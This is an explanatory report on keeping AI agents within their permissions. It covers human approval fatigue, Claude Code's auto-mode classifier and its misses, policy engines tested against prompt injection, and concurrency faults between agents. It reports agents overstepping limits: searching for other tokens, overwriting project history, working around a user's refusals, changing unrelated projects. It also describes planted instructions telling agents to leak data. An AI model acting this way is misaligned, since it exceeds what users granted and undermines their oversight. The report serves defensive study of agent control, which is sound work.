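Many products prompt a person to approve an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally prompted users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent.

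Most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so neither figure alone proves that users are careless. Suppose 3 requests in 100 should be refused. A perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests, but so would someone who refused three in every 100 at random and usually missed all the dangerous ones. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. Users may pay more attention to plans, but plans may also need changes more often.

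A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made reviewing worse, but most testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests, so showing fewer requests would probably not be enough.

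The testers worked in a test environment with no real systems at risk, so engineers protecting their own database might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated reviewer.

### Claude Code's auto mode

That reviewer is auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a research preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and began making the default on most individual and team plans in August. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review. It sends most of the riskier actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

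The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. An agent's explanation of why a deletion is safe therefore can't influence the classifier, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly. It treats any action the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. For example, Anthropic's rules block an agent that searches for other tokens after a login error, as the PocketOS agent did.

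When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

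In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. The testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode missed, and 110 got past both. Adding a human reviewer therefore helps little if that person is tired and clicking through a long series of requests.

Results depend heavily on the test. Tu and Tu cite outside researchers who found that auto mode missed up to 81 per cent of excessive actions, and that 36.8 per cent of actions never reached the classifier. That test used deliberately ambiguous prompts, according to Yan (2026) in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Auto mode does not check edits to project files, and an agent can sometimes use such an edit to achieve the same effect as a command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

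### Rules that people write in advance

People could avoid repeated approval requests by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

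One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on actions a model had flagged. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| How the group controlled the assistant | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Average requests to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
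| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Approval of actions flagged by a model | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that approved everything. Its difference from the group with a model was less certain. Yan found no reliable time saving after counting the time spent writing the rules, although a longer study might find one.

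Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant tried to act. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the seven unrequested actions without affecting any required one, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

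The broad categories partly explain these choices. A person who wants the assistant to pay for the airport ride but not the lounge can't express this with one rule for all spending. "Never" rules also blocked 11 required actions. Participants had no real money or data at risk. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but found a similar gap among the randomly assigned participants.

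In the group with a model, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved them 46 per cent of the time. Asking for approval can therefore give little protection even when the software questions the right action. If nobody has a good reason to permit an action during a task, the operator should forbid it in advance.

### How software practitioners decide

Engineers understand the commands better than Yan's participants would, but they also read selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported,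 and the experiment with paid testers suggests that respondents may overestimate their attention.

About 77 per cent of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access, but 62 per cent would never let an agent see sensitive data. Whether a request was acceptable could also depend on the task and on whether the agent was working in a sandbox or in production.

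One practitioner denied several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. It also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but its task did not include.

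Salerno and colleagues suggest that software should distinguish refusing one command from ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence that a user wants to allow an action permanently, since the user may just have been tired or in a hurry.

### Which decisions to give a person

People can be most useful before the task starts, when they set the agent's capability ceiling and decide what it must never do. During the task, they should approve or reject requests for access beyond the original grant, and the few actions that are sometimes right but could do serious or irreversible harm. These decisions often depend on facts that the software lacks, such as whether the accounting team is using a table tonight. Approving a plan is also more useful than approving each command in it, provided that software prevents the agent from departing from the plan.

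Routine actions that are easy to reverse can run without approval within narrow permission limits. People then have fewer requests to review and more reason to read each one.

Suppose the alert agent finds that the catalogue application has lost permission to write to its database, and asks an administrator to restore it. Salerno and colleagues' findings suggest that the request should show the administrator what the agent wants to access, how the action fits the task and whether anyone can undo it. A complete request might look like the following example, whose details are invented.

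| What the administrator needs to know | In the catalogue incident |
|---|---|
| The exact change and its target | Let the catalogue application write to the `products` table in production |
| What the user asked for | Restore service; the engineer did not mention access rules |
| Why the agent proposes it | The application's writes have failed since 02:51 |
| Who else it could affect | The accounting software reads the same table |
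| Whether it can be undone | The old rule can be restored, but anything written in the meantime would remain |
| How long the agent's extra access lasts | Ten minutes |
| What a refusal covers | Every change to access rules during this task |

The harness should fill in as much of the approval request as it can from its own records. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier because they might be persuasive and wrong, and they can mislead a person in the same way. The administrator needs the agent's reason, but the request should label it as the agent's and link to the log entries it is based on.

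Clear information does not guarantee good decisions. Yan's approval requests already described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, but the people who reviewed every action still approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Salerno and colleagues based their proposals on what practitioners told them and did not test whether the changes improve decisions.

The administrator's refusal must also change what the agent can do. If the harness only reports that one command failed, the agent may look for another way to change the access rule. The software that issues the agent's credentials should withdraw permission to change the rule from the agent and any sub-agents for the rest of the task.

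## Where should access be enforced, and should rules or an AI model decide?

An administrator's refusal works only if software between the model and the database blocks the request. Software can do this at several points along the request's path, and different information about the request is available at each.

### One database request, five enforcement points

Suppose the shop's alert agent needs to read the catalogue's most recent failed writes. Its model calls a tool named `query_database` with a statement in SQL, the language most databases use. The harness passes the call to an MCP server, which runs inside an operating-system sandbox that limits the files, programs and connections it can use. The server connects through the company's network exit to the database, which runs the statement.

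| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool's name and arguments, the task and who started it | A tool or argument outside the task's permissions | What the tool server does after receiving the call |
| Tool server | The arguments, the caller's token and the statement it will send | A statement that its own rules forbid | Why the agent made the call |
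| Sandbox | The files, programs and addresses that the server tries to use | Anything not on its list | The meaning of a statement sent over a permitted connection |
| Network exit | The destination and type of traffic | A connection to an unapproved destination | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| Database | The login, the statement and the tables it affects | A statement that the login may not run | The person and task behind a shared login |

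Silverlock's design, the Agent Access Model, enforces access in both the harness and the network because each covers gaps in the other. The harness can distinguish a read from an update, but an agent that runs its own commands may open a connection without using the harness's tools. The network exit covers that connection too, but it can check details such as a message's recipient only if the protocol exposes them or a trusted proxy decrypts the traffic. The database receives the actual statement, so a read-only login would stop a deletion that every earlier check missed.

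A rule also has to apply at a level where it is clear what a request will do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. A rule about clicks would make little sense, but the web request produced by a click shows whether the click will post a comment or delete a project, so a system called ceLLMate applies its rules to web requests. A sandbox around a database tool has a similar problem, because one permitted connection can carry either a harmless query or a command to delete a table.

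An operating system can enforce finer limits than a list of files and addresses. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an experiment that puts an agent in a compartment of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and connects it only to the functions its task needs. But the list of functions comes from a benchmark's reference solutions, which an operator would not have for real work.

Enforcement software has faults of its own. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* cites high-severity flaws in MCP development tools, including one that reportedly let an outsider run code without logging in. Silverlock recommends that the harness and the network fail independently where possible, so that a fault in one does not let requests past the other. Both still rely on the same task policy, so both must refuse requests if the system that supplies it fails.

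### Checking the request that will run

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* advises operators to authorise every tool call against a written policy before it runs. This protects the database only if the tool server runs exactly what the harness approved. Suppose the alert agent asks to run a file called `repair.sql`. The harness reads the file, finds a harmless statement and approves the call, but another process changes the file before the tool server opens it. The server then runs SQL that the harness never checked. Similarly, if a call refers to "the current database" and that setting switches from staging to production just after the check, a call approved for staging runs on production.

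The Agent Access Model prevents this by locking the whole request before approval, including its target, its recipient and any arguments that affect its scope. For `repair.sql`, the request would have to contain the SQL statements, because the file name does not determine what will run.

Approving a sequence of tools without restricting their arguments leaves a similar gap. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, which plans its tool calls from the user's request alone. In one test, a homeowner asked it to give a daughter access to the house, using the identity number in a recent message. CaMeL called the right tools in the right order, but text planted in the message supplied a stranger's number, and the system let the stranger in.

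### Four ways to express the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls access with rules about individual tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user on Slack, so a language model proposes permission to read emails and post on Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow posts only to that user. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent's attempt fails because no rule allows it to send email.

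The language model proposes each change, but a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the change adds permissions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The symbol ⊆ means that the new policy allows only what the old one allowed. Any other change needs approval. The solver can prove that an update adds permission to send email, but it cannot determine whether the task needs that permission. It also does not check whether the first policy was too broad.

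SEAGENT, designed by Ji and colleagues, bases its rules on where information has travelled. People or software label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. SEAGENT then records how information flows between agents and tools as the agents work. One rule blocks sensitive changes that follow unfiltered text from outside. Another blocks calls to sensitive tools when an unverified agent started the chain of messages, even if a trusted agent makes the call.

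If no rule matches, SEAGENT allows the action. A forgotten rule in SEAGENT may therefore let a harmful action through, whereas one in Progent blocks legitimate work.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) enforces access with a sandbox. Each MCP server has a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, much like an Android app's permissions. The user then approves specifics, such as one folder or web address. AgentBound runs the server in a container that blocks everything else, without requiring changes to the server's code.

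*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. It normally classes tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. When the agent proposes only reads, all the low-risk tools stay available. When it proposes only changes, it gets only the tools it named. If it proposes both, the changes have to wait for a later step. A second model then judges each change from a short summary of the task's progress, without access to the agent's reasoning. But the summary draws on tool output, so a malicious log entry could still influence that judgement indirectly.

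### What the tests found

Three of the four designs were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. AgentBound was instead tested with malicious or vulnerable MCP servers.

| Design | Test conditions | Main result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo with GPT-4o, approving every added permission automatically | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | 6% of policy updates added permissions and would normally need approval |
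| SEAGENT | AgentDojo, with labels that people had checked | Successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 0% | False refusals in 0% to 5.1% of tasks on another benchmark; 3 to 6 milliseconds for policy checks |
| AgentBound | Four servers from a public dataset and ten from a security challenge | Stopped two of the four and six of the ten, plus part of another | 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at start-up; under a millisecond per operation |
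| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo, compared with its four built-in defences | Fewer successful attacks than any of them, and more tasks completed than with no defence | About 1.85 times the delay and twice the cost |

These results can't be used to rank the designs, because the models, labels and attacks differed. They also provide little evidence about accidental damage, because the attack tests counted only actions that an attacker had tried to cause.

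Progent's result is encouraging because Shi and colleagues set the test to approve every added permission, as a careless user might. The first policy, without updates, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5 per cent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. With a human reviewer, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject dangerous additions. Paid testers missed most of Anthropic's dangerous commands, which suggests that many reviewers would do worse.

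*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects to Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because malicious text may cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver prevents updates from loosening the limits silently, but a person can still approve a bad update.

SEAGENT's zero depends on correct labels. The false refusals came from two tasks in which an agent read Wikipedia, which Ji and colleagues had labelled as unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. The alert agent could have the same problem every night, because its logs contain whatever customers type into the search box. If the shop labels the logs as unfiltered, SEAGENT's rule may block the restart. Labelling them as trusted would allow the restart but remove the protection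 against malicious log entries.

AgentBound stopped servers from contacting unapproved addresses, but did not stop an SQL injection, an attack that hides a database command in ordinary input. The server needed the database, so AgentBound allowed the connection that carried the harmful command. A restricted database login would have been a better defence.

Bühler and colleagues also generated manifests automatically and reported 80.9 per cent accuracy, but that figure rests on few replies. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted them, four rejected them, and most of the others did not answer. In a separate comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote for 48 servers, 23 of the 29 errors were missing permissions, which would cause AgentBound to refuse legitimate actions.

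A list of allowed tools is a weaker control than rules that also examine each call's arguments. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs on 76 tasks. Attacks reached a harmful step 9.6 per cent of the time with a tool list alone and 2.0 per cent with the full audit. However, a replay cannot show whether, after a refusal, an agent would have found another way to do harm or to finish its legitimate task.

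Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed way to evaluate least-privilege systems. They would measure prevented attacks, but also false refusals, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing access systems and the quality of the audit record.

### Removing access after a protected read

In the Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, an identity broker issues each task's credential, and an access engine checks every action against the capability ceiling. The harness and network enforce the decisions. An activity log and the Grant Review Loop help the operator improve later templates.

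The model's Trust Ratchet removes permissions during a task and never restores them within it. Its main purpose is to stop an agent from sending out data it has just read. Silverlock explains it with the agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night:

1. A scheduler starts the task in its "Baseline" state. The agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a result to the finance channel.
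2. The agent requests the report. The operator's policy classes the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
3. The system moves the task to its "Restricted" state, which removes access to the processor and its support desk but keeps the ledgers and the finance channel.
4. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the harness releases the report to the model.
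5. The agent reads the ledgers, one of which contains planted text telling it to send the full account history to the support desk. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses. The network separately refuses a direct connection.
6. Trusted software checks that the result has the permitted format, stores it and returns a reference. The agent uses the reference to post the result, so it cannot add text of its own.

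SEAGENT's information-flow rules might also block the attempt in step 5, but only when the agent made the second call. The Trust Ratchet removes the permission before the model receives the report. It is also stricter than Progent, which lets a person approve extra access partway through a task. Under the Trust Ratchet, the operator has to authorise a new task in a fresh environment to grant that access. Any protected data carried into the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised process lifts them.

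The reconciliation example also shows the drawback. The agent loses access to the support desk before it receives the report, so it has not yet compared anything. If it then finds a discrepancy that only the processor can explain, somebody has to authorise a second task. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet policy will refuse harmless actions along with harmful ones.

The ratchet cannot prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, an output format that allows too much, or a connection outside the enforcement points. It also does little against destructive changes unless the policy removes the permissions needed to make them. If the shop let an agent delete orders throughout a task, closing its email connection would not protect the orders.

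Silverlock leaves open how to control access for an agent that serves several people. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both ask an agent questions in a shared channel. If the agent has used Alice's access to summarise a document containing the figures, its answer to Bob could reveal them. The operator can keep Alice's and Bob's work separate or give the agent only the access they both have, but either choice makes a shared agent less useful.

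### A reasoning system above fixed rules

Google's Beyond Zero also decides on each action separately, but uses AI to help (Valente and Zalewski, *Beyond Zero*, May 2026). Fixed rules set a minimum, called the floor. Above it, a reasoning engine considers the person or agent making the request, their current work and other recent actions, and the data's sensitivity. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge.

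A challenge may require a person to explain the request, touch a security key or get the data owner's approval. If the risk appears more serious, the system can apply a containment, which removes some or all of the person's or agent's access. Sometimes only the security team can lift a containment.

The engine has to make many decisions without slowing people down, so AI prepares much of the information in advance. It can classify documents and use personnel records to work out who is assigned to which project. When a request arrives, the engine applies fast rules to those facts. Slower analysis looks for broader patterns, such as an employee opening 500 per cent more files than colleagues, and can intervene later.

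Valente and Zalewski give the example of SalesGenie, an internal agent authorised to read sales reports. While a salesperson is using it, SalesGenie tries to open a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive. Google's older system, BeyondCorp, allows the request because the salesperson and the agent both have valid identities and permission to read sales reports.

Beyond Zero also considers that the salesperson handles financial-services customers in one region and has recently tried to open other unrelated material, and that usually only the strategy and finance teams read the planning document. A policy requires anyone opening data in the document's class to have a relevant work assignment, which the salesperson lacks. The system therefore asks the salesperson to confirm that the request was intentional and to get approval from the team that owns the document. When the salesperson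 fails these challenges and the slower analysis finds further signs of risk, the system contains the salesperson's access.

The example depends less on AI judgement than it appears to, because a fixed rule about work assignments triggers the challenges. An ordinary attribute-based system could enforce that rule if it had accurate facts. AI is more useful for keeping those facts current and for connecting this request with the salesperson's earlier behaviour. Narrower original permissions would also have worked. If SalesGenie could have opened only sales reports, no system would have needed to assess its reasons for opening a planning document.

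### Can fixed limits and AI judgement work together?

Before an agent starts, its operator can read the fixed limits and test them with sample requests. But fixed limits apply even when there is a good reason for an exception. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that sandboxes may block legitimate operations that need broader access, and that policy errors can break an agent's normal functions. Noyan's rules about risky pairs of permissions, for example, blocked some legitimate tasks.

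Silverlock responds that false refusals provide evidence for improving the next template. This works well for a nightly job, which produces new evidence every day, but less well for a rare incident, when the agent needs to succeed the first time.

Valente and Zalewski argue that fixed policies cannot capture how work changes in a large company. In another of their examples, an attacker buys a contractor's stolen login and uses it to open documents unrelated to the contractor's work. A check of the login alone would find nothing wrong, but the reasoning engine can detect the mismatch and request approval from the documents' owner.

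The objection to the reasoning engine is that the text it examines may influence it. Beyond Zero can use records of an agent's prompts, plans and tool calls to judge whether an action matches the user's intention. Silverlock points out that an attacker who can get text to the agent may also be able to shape those records. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. All of them sometimes obeyed planted instructions, with attack success rates of 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Those models were not judging access requests, so the rates do not apply directly to models that do. But attackers can target an access judge too, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that they can use automated search to find harmless-looking inputs that cause a model to make the wrong decision.

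Beyond Zero's design partly addresses this problem. Much of its evidence comes from personnel records, document classifications and access histories, which the author of a malicious support ticket would find hard to change. The fixed minimum still applies if the engine makes a mistake.

This answer is convincing when the engine can only add restrictions. However, Valente and Zalewski also expect later versions to skip some security checks when the risk seems low. An attacker who misled the engine could then remove a protection. An operator could prevent this with fixed rules that specify which checks no model may skip.

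Silverlock considers the two designs compatible, because the Agent Access Model can limit which actions Beyond Zero's engine has to evaluate. With SalesGenie, a template could restrict the agent to sales reports, which would block the request for the planning document before it reached the engine. The engine could then challenge an unusual request for thousands of sales reports.

Beyond Zero and the Agent Access Model differ more on what human approval can do. In Beyond Zero, passing a challenge can let the current request proceed. In the Agent Access Model, a person can approve a high-risk action that the task already permits, but can't add a permission or restore one that the Trust Ratchet has removed. This stricter rule is safer when protected data is already in the model's context, because the person approving the request may not know what else the agent has read. Beyond Zero's more flexible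 rule is more useful when the agent discovers mid-task that it needs more access.

In the catalogue incident, the shop could use fixed rules to block actions such as deleting tables or emailing customer data. An AI model could then check the actions that the rules allow and flag, for example, a restart of the whole server group while customers are paying. The model should be able to block an action or refer it to a person, but not to allow anything the rules forbid. This arrangement would still block some legitimate actions, and the second check would add some delay, as AgenTRIM's results suggest. The shop could limit the delay by sending only high-risk actions to the model.

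Neither Cloudflare nor Google has published operating results showing how often its design refuses legitimate work or stops real damage. Silverlock describes an architecture and a worked example but gives no measurements from a deployment. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) say that Google's early internal prototypes and deployments have made it better at detecting access abuse and protecting intellectual property. They give no figures but promise later papers with data on the implementation.

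In the meantime, an operator could have a reasoning system record its decisions without enforcing them. People could then review the cases where its decisions differ from those of the fixed rules, to see which kinds of work each wrongly blocks.

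## How can authorised agents damage shared state together?

A permission check examines one agent's request at a time, so two agents can pass every check and still leave a shared system in a state that neither would have produced alone. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a clear case on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines called a cluster.

### Two successful agents and one bad image

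In Kubernetes, a deployment specifies which packaged program, called an image, to run and how many copies to run. In the test, a faulty update had put the wrong image on three deployments, named geo, profile and reservation. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of a service that later receives a small share of live traffic. Agent B was to read geo's current image and create a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image.

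| Seconds | Action | What each agent now has wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update puts a bad image on three deployments | |
| 0 to 4.5 | A lists the deployments and finds the three faulty ones | |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one | |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary from the bad image | A's list omits the canary |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three deployments on its list | B's record of geo's image is out of date |

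Both agents reported success. The canary had no running copies yet, so it triggered no alarm, and the fault would have appeared only when the next release sent live traffic to it. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right image. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found a fourth faulty deployment, the canary, and fixed it.

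Narrower permissions would not have helped, because A's task required listing and repairing deployments, and B's required reading geo and creating a deployment. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently either, since every step was correct when the agent took it. That may be too strong, because A's closing check listed the new canary. A judged it to be outside the incident, but a more thorough agent might have looked at its image.

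### Giving each agent different things to write

A common precaution, dividing the work so that no two agents change the same thing, does not prevent this failure. A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one, but B's write depended on something that A changed after B had read it.

Separate write permissions stop agents from overwriting each other, and they work well for unrelated tasks. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) recommends exclusive resources and separate permissions for sub-agents with tasks such as summarising different documents. Related tasks are harder to separate. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes four agents fixing one software bug, each with its own part to write. All four rely on a shared description of the database. One agent changes the description from PostgreSQL to SQLite after two others have read it. Those two then write a migration script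 and tests for the wrong database, and no error appears.

Khan's S-Bus software logs what each agent fetches from shared storage and blocks an agent from saving its work if anything the agent fetched has since changed. But an agent may rely on something it read many steps earlier. In Khan's main workload, the log for a single step captured only 26.1 per cent of the reads behind the agents' work. Keeping the log for a whole session captured more, though Khan estimates that the true share was still below 70 per cent.

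### Lost updates, stale reads and serialisability

B acted on a value that had since changed, which is called a stale read. In a lost update, two agents read the same value and the second one to write erases the first one's change. Suppose two agents read that the online shop has ten kettles in stock. One records a sale of two by writing eight, then the other records a sale of three by writing seven. The table now shows seven kettles, but the shop has five. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

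A run is serialisable if the agents could have read the same values and produced the same final state by working one at a time, in some order. The canary run is not serialisable. Agent A listed the deployments before agent B created the canary, so A would have to come first. But B read geo's image before A repaired it, so B would also have to come first. Database software can detect such contradictions by recording which agent must precede which. If these requirements never form a loop, the run is serialisable.

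Agents that only read shared material can each work from a fixed version of it. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026) points out that once agents also write shared data or take visible actions, software has to coordinate those writes and actions.

Automation without AI has caused the same kind of fault. In October 2025, customers could not make new connections to AWS's DynamoDB database service in its Northern Virginia cloud region for almost three hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of one program were applying plans that listed the servers behind the service's internet address. Each copy checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached the main address, a second copy had installed a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its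 old one. The second copy's clean-up step then deleted the old plan, which removed every server from the address. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

The slow copy's check was correct when it ran. An agent may spend minutes reasoning between a check and the action that depends on it, so other agents have far more time to make the check out of date.

### Locks, retries and separate copies

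Databases commonly prevent these faults with two-phase locking. Software takes a shared lock for an agent before the agent reads an item and an exclusive lock before the agent writes to it, and holds the locks until the agent finishes. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same item, but none can change it while another agent holds one.

In the canary test, both agents read widely at the start, so they held many shared locks. A could not repair geo because B had a lock on it, and B could not create the canary because A had a lock on the list of deployments. Each agent was waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock, so the software cancelled B's work and made B start again. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

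Holding a lock only during each tool call avoids the long waits but gives almost no protection. In simulations reported in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), four agents working on the same orders averaged 4.91 conflicts per run with such locks and 4.97 without locks. The agents did not hold the locks while they planned, between reading an order and changing it.

Agents are also bad at managing locks themselves. Cursor, which makes the code editor, had agents coordinate through one shared file that they were supposed to lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents forgot to release the lock or changed the file without taking the lock, and that twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Cursor reports in a follow-up that more prompting did not help. Software can take and release locks more reliably, but agents still deadlocked in the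 canary test, where software managed the locks.

Under optimistic concurrency control, each agent works without locks while the software keeps its writes in a private buffer. At the end, the software checks whether anyone has changed what the agent read, and either applies the writes or discards them and has the agent start again. A database transaction that lasts milliseconds loses little when it is retried, but an agent can lose hours of work. In the canary test, B had begun by reading the whole cluster, so each of A's repairs conflicted with that read. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, most of which was still valid, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

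Lin found optimistic checks simpler and more robust than locks. But Cursor's agents, which all had equal status, still avoided difficult tasks. The company then split them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them.

Live systems pose a different problem for optimistic control, because an agent repairing a cluster often cannot hold a change in a buffer. It has to apply the change and observe the effect before choosing the next step.

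Agents that edit code can each work on their own copy, and a tool such as Git merges the copies afterwards. Git detects edits to the same lines, but it doesn't detect when a new file refers to something another agent has deleted. It would also accept a canary configuration with the wrong image if no other agent had edited that file. Agents can't work this way on a running cluster, because nobody can copy it with its live traffic or merge two versions of it later.

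### How CoAgent repairs conflicts

Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent software lets agents work simultaneously and apply their changes immediately. It puts the agents in a fixed order before they start. If agent A comes before agent B, the final result must be the same as if B had started after A finished. Every tool declares what it reads and writes, so CoAgent can tell when actions conflict.

When an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent of the new value. The later agent uses its model to decide whether the change matters and redoes only the affected work. When A repaired geo in the canary test, CoAgent notified B, which reread the image and corrected the canary with one command. This took 6.4 seconds, and B kept the rest of its work.

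Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. Otherwise, two agents could correct each other forever. For example, if one agent must set *x* to half of *y* and the other must set *y* to half of *x*, every change by one would make the other recalculate.

If writes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent may have to undo one. Each reversible tool therefore prepares its inverse before it makes a change. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and rows. CoAgent can then run the inverse without calling a model. Some actions, such as sending an email to an outsider or making a payment, have no inverse, so CoAgent delays them until every earlier agent has finished.

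Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half cluster repairs, and ran ten trials of each pair under each method. They designed the second task in every pair to conflict with the first.

| Method | Canary test | Canary correct? | Average speed over ten pairs, relative to one agent at a time | Cost of coordination over ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00× | None |
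| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5× | None |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic retry | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83× the token cost |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4× | 1.15× the token cost |

Without coordination, 13 per cent of trials ended correctly. Every pair was built to conflict, so this figure does not show how often agents interfere in ordinary work. CoAgent came within 5 per cent of the correctness of running one agent at a time. In five of its 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

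Costs also vary with the workload. In Khan's tests of verified coordination software, an optimistic method added about 8 per cent to token use on one workload. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with one model and up to 2.3 times with another.

### What CoAgent's guarantee assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state is serialisable under three assumptions:

- Each agent would complete its task correctly if it ran alone.
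- Every action goes through a tool that declares its effects accurately, and agents deal with notifications before they act again.
- An agent that receives a notification correctly identifies and repairs the work it affects.

Under the last assumption, the safeguard depends on a model's judgement. CoAgent therefore reduces accidents between competent agents, but it cannot be the main protection against an untrusted agent, which might ignore a notification.

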